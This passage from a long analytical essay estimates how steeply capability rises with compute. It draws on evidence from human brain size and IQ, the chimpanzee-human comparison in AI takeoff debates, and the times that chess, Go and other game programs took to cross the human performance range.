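Other factors probably explain some of the association between brain size and intelligence. Children in richer families may get better food and better schools, which could increase both their brain size and their test scores. Comparing siblings removes most such differences, because siblings share parents and usually a home.

Early sibling studies had fewer than 100 participants each and found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found a within-family correlation of 0.18 between brain size and intelligence among 1,022 participants with brain scans. In a second sample of 2,698 people, the within-family correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, so they should be compared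 with the correlation of about 0.25 found in studies of unrelated people. The association is perhaps a quarter weaker within families. A correlation of 0.18 still gives a slope of 3.7 if one SD of brain size is 12%, and 4.6 if it is 9.5%.

Siblings can differ in health or in the mutations they carry, so these studies don't settle whether brain size raises intelligence. If it does, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ. Variants that raise IQ needn't enlarge the brain, because they could work in some other way, such as by changing how synapses adjust. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants with the clearest effects on brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction as volume, but only 151 of the 243 variants with the clearest effects on IQ (62%) shifted volume in the same direction as IQ. Lee and Morris conclude that the link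 between brain size and intelligence is probably causal.

They add that the pattern weakens when larger studies find more variants that affect brain size. They prefer the explanation that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. The slope calculation needs the spread in whatever trait actually affects intelligence, so if neuron counts vary more or less than volume does, the true slope could be shallower or steeper than the estimates above.

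Redwood Research raises two further worries. Ageing shrinks the brain and lowers IQ in other ways, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are larger and also better in other ways. The UK Biobank studies adjusted for age, but people of the same age have aged by different amounts. Cox and colleagues found that a set of brain measures, including the condition of the white matter, accounted for 13.6% of the differences in intelligence among older participants but only 5.4% among the middle-aged, so ageing contributes to the overall relationship between brains and test scores. For volume alone, however, Nave and colleagues found that the correlation was no stronger among the oldest participants and, if anything, weaker, at 0.15.

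Harmful mutations are harder to rule out as an explanation. If general damage to the brain explained the association, variants that lower IQ should usually shrink the brain too, but only 62% of the 243 variants fit that pattern, not far above the 50% expected by chance. However, these variants are mostly common and have tiny effects, and rare, more damaging mutations might behave differently. Nave and colleagues also can't rule out that using the brain more makes it larger.

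Brain size, or something closely tied to it, probably has a real effect on intelligence, but small differences in size between human brains probably matter somewhat less than the raw correlations imply.

### From 12% to tenfold

A slope per OOM describes the effect of a tenfold increase, but no healthy adult's brain is ten times the size of another's. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cm³. The largest was 1.43 times the smallest, a difference of 0.155 OOMs. A full OOM is more than six times that difference, and would take the average UK Biobank brain to almost 12 litres.

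For an extrapolation this large, the shape of the curve matters more than the correlation. Redwood Research and Davidson both assume that every equal percentage increase in brain size adds the same amount of IQ, which gives a gain of 6 SDs for a tenfold larger brain. If every extra 100 cm³ added the same amount instead, the gain would be 22 SDs, because a tenfold larger brain is 900% larger, or 75 SDs of volume. The two assumptions give almost identical predictions within the human range, so it is hard to tell from human data which is right. A curve that flattens just beyond the human range would fit about equally well and might give a gain of only 1 or 2 SDs.

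Nave and colleagues saw signs that the relationship between brain size and intelligence is weaker or absent among people with unusually small or large brains. But few people have such brains, and some who do may have medical conditions that affect brain development, so this is weak evidence about what a healthy larger brain could do.

The human data are more informative about small increases. Over the 1.43-fold range in that sample, a slope of 6 gives 0.93 SDs, or 14 IQ points, without extrapolation. A 1.43-fold increase in compute is much smaller than the step AI developers usually take between generations of models.

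Even among humans, volume is an imperfect measure of a brain's computing ability. Cox and colleagues note that men's brains are on average 1.41 SDs larger than women's. Their correlation of 0.276 would therefore predict a difference of about 6 IQ points, yet studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features compensate, such as the thicker cortex that women have on average. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, also warn against treating brain size as equivalent to intelligence.

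Redwood Research gives the brain comparison less weight than the record of language models because it expects AI systems that automate AI research to roughly follow the trend of past models. The comparison still raises Redwood's overall estimate somewhat. Redwood also expects the returns to move closer to those in the human brain as AI progresses, at least once systems are well beyond human level.

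### The differences that size doesn't explain

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. *Beyond a bigger brain* (2015) found that volume and many other structural measurements from brain scans together accounted for about 20%. The remaining 80% comes from features that these scans didn't capture, from experience, or from noise in the tests.

Dividing the IQ gap between two groups by the difference in their brain sizes gives too steep a slope. Suppose the groups are 30 IQ points, or 2 SDs, apart. With a correlation of 0.25, their brains differ by half an SD on average, which is about 6% in volume. Dividing 2 SDs by that difference gives a slope of about 80 SDs per OOM. For the same data, the method in the earlier calculations, which estimates how much IQ goes with extra volume, gives 5. The results differ by a factor of $1/\rho^2$, or 16,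 because the division attributes the whole IQ gap to volume, including the part that has other causes. Anyone who argues that a little more compute must go a long way because geniuses have much the same brains as everyone else is in effect doing the same division.

A better version of the argument is that small changes in how a brain is built, rather than more compute, can produce large gains. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an essay on an internet forum, uses Albert Einstein as its example. In 1905, while working full-time in a patent office, Einstein published special relativity, the theory of light quanta and an explanation of Brownian motion. His brain did not need three times the training compute of an ordinary physics professor's. The essay attributes his advantage to "hyperparameters", the settings that developers choose before training a model, such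 as its number of layers. The brain presumably has inherited counterparts to these. Doubling the training compute seems like a larger change than slightly luckier settings, but if brains worked like current language models, doubling it would not obviously turn a great physics professor into Einstein. So either gains in ability start to cascade somewhere around the level of genius, or brains gain more from scaling than language models do.

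A better-built brain has more effective compute. If the slope is 1, someone 5 SDs above the median has 100,000 times the median person's effective compute, in about the same amount of tissue. If the slope is 6, the factor is less than 7. Einstein's example is therefore consistent with either a shallow or a steep slope. It does suggest that large gains in effective compute could take few additional resources, if AI systems have settings left to improve, as human brains apparently do. How language models are built clearly matters too, since they vary so much in how efficiently they use compute.

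The main dispute is whether much is left to improve. One reader of the essay replied that evolution had little reason to make people good at abstract physics, so a few lucky changes could make a large difference. AI developers deliberately train their systems for abstract reasoning and have probably found many of the equivalent changes already. The essay considers the related possibility that evolution suppressed traits such as unusual reflectiveness because they led to fewer children, and that Einstein had less of this suppression than most. It argues that Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann would still be surprisingly far ahead of others with the same luck. A second reader, who found the first reader's explanation at least partly right, noted that von Neumann reportedly envied Einstein's physical intuition, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill. This looks more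 like a difference in strengths than the result of both men passing a common threshold.

### Mutational load

The other reading is that differences between people are very weak evidence about how hard it is to build something more intelligent. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) argues this with an analogy, in which a yard is full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. The slowest may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. A home-made car that is equally slow lacks that advantage, and making it as fast as the fastest rocket car could take centuries of engineering. Someone whose home-made car matches the slowest rocket car therefore can't assume it will soon match the fastest.

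In the same way, the most intelligent people may have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, which natural selection gradually removes. Those that remain at any time are called the mutational load. The resulting spread in intelligence depends on how often mutations arise, how strongly selection acts against them, and how much harm a typical mutation does. These factors have little to do with how hard it would be to design a better brain, so we would see a wide spread whether that was hard or easy. Grace allows that the spread would be informative if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

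A reader asked Grace whether computers might also quickly become better copies of an existing design. Grace replied that the best AI system is by definition the best design anyone has. With so much effort going into the field, Grace argued, it would be strange if developers had a much better design but only broken copies of it.

There is direct evidence that harmful mutations affect cognition. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) examined the protein-coding DNA of 76,783 UK Biobank participants without schizophrenia. Those who had rare variants that cut short or otherwise damage proteins, in genes that tolerate damage poorly, scored lower on general cognition. But such mutations are probably not the whole explanation. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*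 (2023) reports that earlier studies had found nearly 4,000 sites where common variants have small effects on cognition. Selection has had many generations to remove common variants, so these are probably at most very mildly harmful, and some may be ordinary differences in design.

Slate Star Codex points out that most harmful mutations should make a brain less efficient for its size without making it smaller. If so, mutational load mainly explains the large part of IQ variation that is unrelated to brain volume. This is a good reply to anyone who infers rapid AI progress from how similar Einstein's brain was to other people's, but it is a much weaker objection to the 3 or 4 SDs per OOM that the sibling studies imply.

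## The comparison between chimpanzees and humans

Human and chimpanzee brains differ in size much more than the brains of any two healthy adults do. People who expect AI to improve very quickly near the human level often argue as follows:

1. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, a difference of about half an OOM.
2. The two brains have much the same design.
3. Humans have science, cities and spacecraft, and chimpanzees have nothing comparable.
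4. So a small increase in compute near this level can produce a very large jump in ability, and AI systems may make a similar jump.

The conclusion also holds only if the extra brain size caused the gap, rather than something else that changed over the same period, and if compute affects capability in AI systems the way size does in brains.

Chimpanzees and humans can also be compared by evolutionary time instead of brain size. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, puts about seven million years between chimpanzees and humans, out of roughly 500 million since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. The essay acknowledges that this comparison is forced. Years of evolution also don't measure compute, so the comparison of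 brain sizes bears more directly on the slope.

### Neurons and brain design

The first premise is roughly right. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion neurons for humans, 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. Humans therefore have 3.1 times as many neurons as chimpanzees, or 0.49 orders of magnitude more.

The gap is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives about 16 billion neurons there for humans, and *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) gives about 8 billion for chimpanzees, a difference of a factor of two, or 0.3 OOMs. The human figure is uncertain. Three studies found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. The lowest individual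 count, 7.2 billion, is below the chimpanzee average, and that person presumably had language. Some of this spread is probably measurement error, but it suggests that the number of cortical neurons is not the main thing separating the two species.

Elephants show that total brain size can be misleading. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's and has 257 billion neurons. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, possibly because of specialisation in sensing and movement, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex.

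The second premise has good support at a coarse level. Herculano-Houzel (2012) describes the human brain as "remarkable, yet not extraordinary" and as "a scaled-up primate brain". *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate with that many neurons, and that its cortex has the expected volumes of grey and white matter. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also as expected, and is not the highest among primates.

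Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, grew disproportionately in humans. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements in which it makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex but 17% of the chimpanzee's. A 2016 study, covered in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, found no relative expansion in the number of prefrontal neurons. *A Brain for Speech* takes a middle position, arguing that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other higher-order areas, while areas for basic sensation and movement changed less.

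Slight changes in gene regulation could explain part of the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees by lengthening growth before birth. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish. One phase in the division of the cells that produce neurons lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue.

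None of this shows that the two brains are wired alike. The scaling rules describe mass, volume and cell counts. Two neural networks of the same size can have very different abilities if their connections differ.

Explaining the gap by size has another problem. Astral Codex Ten points out that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* puts the macaque brain at 6.4 billion neurons, which makes the first step 0.64 OOMs and the second 0.49. If every OOM added the same amount of ability, the first step should have brought the larger gain. So either ability began to rise much faster with size somewhere between chimpanzees and humans, or something other than size changed.

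### What the growth of hominid brains implies

Yudkowsky thought that we can learn very little from the fourfold difference in brain size alone, because most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If quadrupling the brain size of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

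Yudkowsky instead concludes from the growth of hominid brains that better wiring made additional neurons more valuable. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If spending a little more of that energy on the immune system would leave more descendants than spending it on the brain, natural selection will shift energy to the immune system until the two returns are about equal. Now suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it can do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, or more neurons would add little thinking, the brain should shrink and the body should use the savings elsewhere. But hominid brains became about four times as large. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

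This is an argument about fitness, meaning reproductive success, and fitness is two steps away from brain size. If $N$ is the number of neurons, $I$ is intelligence and $F$ is fitness, then

$$\frac{dF}{dN} = \frac{dF}{dI} \times \frac{dI}{dN}$$

The growth of hominid brains is evidence that the left-hand side rose. The slope depends on the last term, the intelligence gained from extra neurons. But that term could have stayed the same while intelligence became more useful, for example because hominids lived in larger groups with cleverer rivals.

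The same ambiguity makes it hard to infer an upper limit. Human brains have not kept growing, and Neanderthals may have had larger ones than modern humans. Difficult births could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but many people have somewhat larger heads than average, and their mothers survived giving birth to them. Yudkowsky therefore infers that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains as such. Either extra neurons stopped adding much intelligence, or extra intelligence stopped leading to many more children, as with von Neumann, who had only one.

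Yudkowsky does think the record rules out the view that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more physical hardware. Getting from *Australopithecus* to humans took better algorithms and about four times the hardware, not a hundred times. The record is weaker evidence about effective compute, which better wiring also raises. If evolution made the brain's algorithms hundreds of times as efficient along the way, capability could still rise only slowly with effective compute.

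### Selection for other abilities

Christiano made a different objection in a 2018 blog post, according to *Changing selection pressures argument* on Issa Rice's wiki. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or passing on culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but selection for those changes was weak. Evolution doesn't select traits because they will help a species' distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, even if the group gains a great deal. Once circumstances changed and these skills began to increase reproductive success, they could improve quickly.

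Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The jump happens because the company neglected sales for years, so it is weak evidence of how sales normally respond to effort. But AI developers care about usefulness all along, so Christiano expects them to make any easy change that would make their systems much more useful, and usefulness to rise more smoothly as a result.

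Comparing chimpanzees with humans is like comparing a small model that nobody trained for a test with a larger model that was trained for it, which would greatly exaggerate the effect of compute. A fairer comparison would use an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that evolution had selected for human kinds of success. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests that such an animal would be humanlike but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also doubts that humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids at prospering physically and socially in the short term, which is what evolution did select for.

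The history of language models fits Christiano's view reasonably well. The models had many paying users while they were still much worse than professionals at most work, whereas a chimpanzee is almost useless for office work.

In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless mainly because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear plant requires mastering physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that our ancestors never needed. Humans can do it with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. So a modest change to an ape brain can apparently make it capable of learning many fields at once, even without selection for any of them.

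This is a good point, and Christiano's objection doesn't fully answer it. Weak selection for technology can explain why the abilities came late, but not why so many came together. Yudkowsky accepts, though, that the path should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't be given much weight.

### Whether developers would miss a simple change

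In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) splits Christiano's objection into two questions: whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. Ngo gives a yes to the first question a 50% chance and a yes to the second 30%. If the objection requires a yes to both and the two are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding. But Ngo calls these guesses speculative and reports moving only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off.

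On the first question, Ngo considers why no other animal has even a simple language, including parrots, which can pronounce words. One possible explanation, with a 40% chance of being the most important, is that culture isn't much use to a species until its memory, reasoning and social skills are already good. Copying errors could have this effect. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about 10 generations on average, and at 95% it lasts about 20. Suppose a group also invents one new skill per generation. The number of skills it holds will settle at

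$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the chance of correct copying. Improving $p$ from 50% to 60% takes the group from 2 skills to 2.5, while improving it from 90% to 99% takes the group from 10 to 100. Steady improvement in individual brains could therefore lead to an abrupt expansion of culture, even under steady selection. In reality some skills are much easier to copy than others, which would smooth the transition, because catching fish could become part of a culture long before house-building did.

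Ngo gives 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution didn't select for culture directly. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners have to worry about lies. Ngo has doubts about this explanation because other cooperative behaviour overcame similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. Still, Ngo finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. Ngo gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that such skills are too complex to evolve without humanlike abilities already in place.

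If the first or last explanation is right, the jump came at least partly from how abilities depend on each other, and AI developers could see a similar jump no matter how carefully they aim for usefulness.

Ngo's second question is whether AI developers could neglect an important ability, as evolution did. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early versions. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Developers write the training procedure, but training produces most of a network's internal design, which they don't understand well. They may also train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other work, in which case training could miss an important ability.

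Missing an idea for a few years matters more if ideas and compute are complements, meaning that an idea helps more when there is more compute. A discovery that would have brought a modest gain with little compute could then bring a much larger one with the compute available years later. Davidson's example of algorithms that help more in larger training runs suggests that some ideas work this way.

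These are good reasons to doubt that developers find every simple improvement promptly, but weaker reasons to expect another gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Developers can learn from the example of human intelligence, and they run many experiments specifically to find what they have missed. Ngo also notes that people can fill in for an ability that an AI system lacks, so a system can be valuable even when it lacks important skills, whereas an animal with similar deficits would die. Gaining the missing ability would then add less to the system's usefulness.

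### Culture as a one-time gain

Much of the gap in the third premise is between societies rather than individuals. No human could build a spacecraft alone, and anatomically modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Chimpanzees do about as well as human infants on some tests of working memory and simple physical reasoning, but they are much worse at learning by imitation. Yudkowsky compares explaining human success to dividing up the return on an investment portfolio. The more of our success we attribute to large populations and writing, the less we can attribute to bigger brains and better algorithms.

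In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that the difference in understanding and technology between humans and chimpanzees is in an important sense a step from zero to one. Humans have symbolic language and cumulative culture, chimpanzees lack them, and a species can acquire them only once. If so, we shouldn't expect AI to be to us what we are to chimpanzees.

Language models also don't have to take this step for themselves. Early humans gained little from being good at learning from others until there was a store of knowledge to learn from, and that store couldn't grow without good learners. The store and the ability to learn from it then grew together, which may be why the change was so fast. A language model has a huge store of human writing from the start of its training, and even a weak model benefits from getting better at using it.

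In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the related prediction that AI training will create an inner learning process that improves much faster than the training itself, just as human civilisation outpaced genetic evolution. Civilisation advanced quickly partly because culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned instead of starting again. AI training already stores what a model learns from human culture in the model's weights, so there is less of a bottleneck to remove.

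One reply to the cultural objection is that culture itself depended on the brain. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that can transfer skills directly from one brain to another, and suspects that they still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. If a modest change in the brain made culture possible, then that change had enormous effects, even if they took a long time to appear.

Yudkowsky also argues that humans may have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. People need years to pass on a skill, and most of what an expert knows is lost when they die. AI systems could copy whole skills perfectly and run thousands of copies of their best researcher. One objection is that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little might bring a much larger gain than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press only made an existing process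 more efficient, but it preceded larger gains than writing did.

Other kinds of thresholds may lie ahead. Humans can't rewrite their own source code, expand onto new hardware or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. Every improvement is a one-time gain, since an invention such as the steam engine can be made only once, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for such gains to end with humans. He concedes that claims about one-time gains are hard to confirm or refute from records of past growth.

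That concession weakens both sides' arguments. Culture probably explains most of the difference in technology, and AI systems have already received much of the same benefit from it. Another threshold is possible, but humans having crossed one doesn't show where the next is or how much compute it would take to reach. Some proposed thresholds also wouldn't arrive suddenly near human level. For instance, developers can already copy a model perfectly, whether it is weak or strong.

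### Estimating a slope for AI

To calculate a slope from the comparison, we would need to know the gap in individual ability and the gap in effective compute, and nobody has measured either. No test can show how many human standard deviations separate chimpanzees from the average human. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* even rejects the idea that large-brained primates are uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals.

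Suppose, for illustration, that the capability gap between a typical chimpanzee and a typical human is 10 standard deviations, and that culture accounts for either none or half of it. The human brain has about half an order of magnitude more physical compute than the chimpanzee brain, and its better wiring adds an unknown amount of effective compute.

| Gain in efficiency from better wiring | Effective compute gap (OOMs) | Slope if culture explains none of the gap | Slope if culture explains half |
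|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| tenfold | 1.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| thousandfold | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

These slopes, in SDs per OOM, range from close to Redwood Research's estimate for language models to more than twice the highest estimate from human brains. The slope in the first row comes from dividing the whole gap by the difference in size, which is the same mistake as in the argument about Einstein's brain. The figure of 10 SDs is invented, and changing it would change every slope by the same proportion.

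If the estimated slope is 6.7 with an error of 7, roughly the spread of the values in the table, the comparison favours a slope of 4 over a slope of 1 by about 1.3 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should then be 56% confident in the steeper slope.

The comparison is perhaps more useful as a warning about extrapolation. A biologist who knew only about macaques and chimpanzees could have measured the gain in ability from quadrupling the number of neurons, but would not have predicted human abilities from it. Similarly, measuring how capability grows with compute in weaker AI systems could lead us to underestimate later gains if there is a threshold ahead.

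Even then, a steep slope need not produce a sudden jump. AI Impacts points out that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. A sudden jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly, for instance because a new algorithm made much better use of hardware developers already owned.

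## Game-playing programs crossing the human range

Games offer a much better record than brains do. Programs and people can play each other, many of the ratings are public, and in several games AI has gone from beginner level to beyond the best human. If small increases in compute bring large gains near human level, a modest increase should have carried these programs through the human range.

### How long the crossings took

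*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above the best human player. The period starts in 1957 with the first program that could play a complete game, which seems to have had an Elo rating of about 800. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, was at 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall. The start date is less certain than the end date, because the rating of 800 comes from an unsourced graph in a 1999 book, and another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950.

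Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range. Programs were probably better than beginners by 1987, but early ones rarely entered human tournaments, so this date relies on informed guesses by people who knew the programs. The crossing ended in 2017, the year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. That match was in May, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version was stronger than him.

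*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that programs took 33 to 38 years to go from beginner level to the level of the best human player. Arthur Samuel's program reached beginner level between 1956 and 1961. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so programs may have reached the top of the human range a little later.

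*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to cross the human range in this video game, from 1998 to December 2018, when DeepMind's program beat a strong professional 5–0. That opponent ranked about 13th on the professional circuit, so the estimate doesn't include any further time needed to match the best human. The 1998 start date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

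AI crossed the human range far faster in image classification. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that it took three years, from 2012 to 2015, on a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. But the human range here is narrow. The lower end is the median of five people, at 81% correct, and the upper end is one annotator who had studied the categories and got 94.9% correct. Nobody trains for years to label photographs, so we don't know how well a very talented person would do.

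### From years to compute

These durations don't measure how much a given increase in compute improves play, because hardware and methods both improved over the decades. A crossing may also have been slow either because each gain needed a lot of compute or because compute grew slowly.

Chess has good enough records to separate the two. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Computing power grew by 38% a year, or about 6.9 OOMs over the 49 years that programs took to cross the human range. If that range runs from 2 SDs below the median to 5 above, those 7 SDs cover about 2,100 Elo points, so one SD is about 300 points and programs gained about 1 SD per OOM. The line the paper fits through all the programs gives 242 Elo points per OOM, or 0.8 SDs.

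Both figures count only physical compute. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, modern Stockfish can play at Deep Blue's 1997 level on a 1994 desktop, and better algorithms have been equivalent to about two OOMs of compute. Including those two OOMs lowers the slope to about 0.8. This is rough, because some of that progress came after 2006 and the estimate leaves out algorithmic gains made before Deep Blue. A slope between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable.

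Estimates of how much hardware contributed to chess progress differ. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reran old and new versions of Stockfish and attributed only 30 to 50% of a decade's progress to compute. The lower share is probably more accurate for recent chess, because hardware and algorithms improved together and a line fitted to compute alone includes the gains from both. The designers of Deep Blue expected a single program to gain 200 Elo, or about 0.7 SDs, from each OOM increase in hardware speed.

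A bad measure of compute can easily double the estimated Elo gain per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading home-computer program of 1984 is rated 1631 on a 4 MHz chip, and a program on a 1,200 MHz chip passes the best humans by 2005. If clock speed is the measure of compute, this 300-fold increase would imply a gain of almost 500 Elo per OOM. But the newer chip also did much more per clock cycle, and the program was better.

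Chess programs took decades to cross the human range mainly because the crossing required seven to nine orders of magnitude more compute, and compute grew slowly. Effective compute now grows by a little over one order of magnitude a year, so the same crossing would take perhaps six to eight years.

Go shows how quickly better methods can improve play. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, only six months after the first win over a professional. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, later tested two changes to the design of AlphaGo's neural networks on a fixed set of games, and each added about 600 Elo. Thompson and colleagues find that Go programs gain 246 Elo per order of magnitude of hardware, so at that rate the same 1,200 points would take almost five orders of magnitude. AlphaGo also came to need less hardware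 during a game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that the 2015 version used 176 graphics processors, while the much stronger versions of 2017 each needed four of Google's specialised AI chips.

### AlphaGo Zero

The case for a steep slope in games comes mostly from AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without any human games. Its single neural network takes a position, estimates who will win and gives each possible move a probability. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations that follow promising lines of play, using the network to evaluate the positions they reach. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first choice, so training adjusts the network to predict the result of the search, as well as the winner of the game. The improved network then makes the next search better.

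AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Redwood Research estimates from the learning curve that it rose from about 2400 Elo at hour 15 to about 4000 at hour 40, or roughly from the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations among 100,000 players, or about 1.7 among a million. Training time rose by a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 orders of magnitude, so the gain was around 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

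AlphaGo Zero's gains have the usual bias of checkpoints from a single run, and experiments with the board game Hex suggest that this bias can be large. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that each training run follows an S-shaped curve, with little progress at first, then a rapid climb, then a plateau. Measuring the effect of compute itself requires taking the best player from any run at each level of compute, which gives a smoother and shallower curve. In Hex, that curve rises by 500 Elo per order of magnitude of compute, while AlphaGo Zero's climb between hours 15 and 40 works out at about 3,750 Elo per order of magnitude.

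DeepMind also trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, for 40 days. According to Redwood Research, it seems to have needed more compute to reach ratings of both 2400 and 4000, which is some evidence that network size matters a lot. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) worked out the best network size for a given compute budget in two simpler games. AlphaGo Zero's network is far smaller than the best size on their trend. If they are right, a bigger network would have made better use of the compute late in training, and the estimated slope could be too low. But their trend has to be extrapolated a long way to reach Go, so the comparison between the two Go runs seems more relevant.

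Those two runs also give a rough upper bound on the rating gain per OOM between separately trained models. The second run used about 12 times the compute, producing 29 million games with a network twice as deep. The three-day version beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, so it was probably at least 600 points stronger. The Lee Sedol version was rated 3,739 and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so the extra compute added at most about 850 points, or 800 per OOM. This is far below 3,750, but it is only suggestive because the games had different time limits and both programs were already superhuman.

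Redwood Research's final estimate for Go is 2 to 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude of compute. Besides the problems with single runs, it notes that programs in practice moved through the human range more slowly than a slope of 4 implies. It also guesses that the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, crossed the range more slowly than AlphaGo Zero. At a slope of 2, crossing the whole human range would take about 3,200 times as much compute.

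### Controlled experiments

Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaGo Zero's general method, on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Strength rose steadily with compute until the models played perfectly, and a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. The same odds arise in a game of chance where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Strength did not jump at any point, though Jones had wondered whether it would, as if a model had discovered a key insight.

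A steady gain in Elo means that the odds of winning grow as a power of compute. If player $A$ has training compute $C_A$ and player $B$ has $C_B$, then $A$'s expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + (C_B/C_A)^{\alpha}}$$

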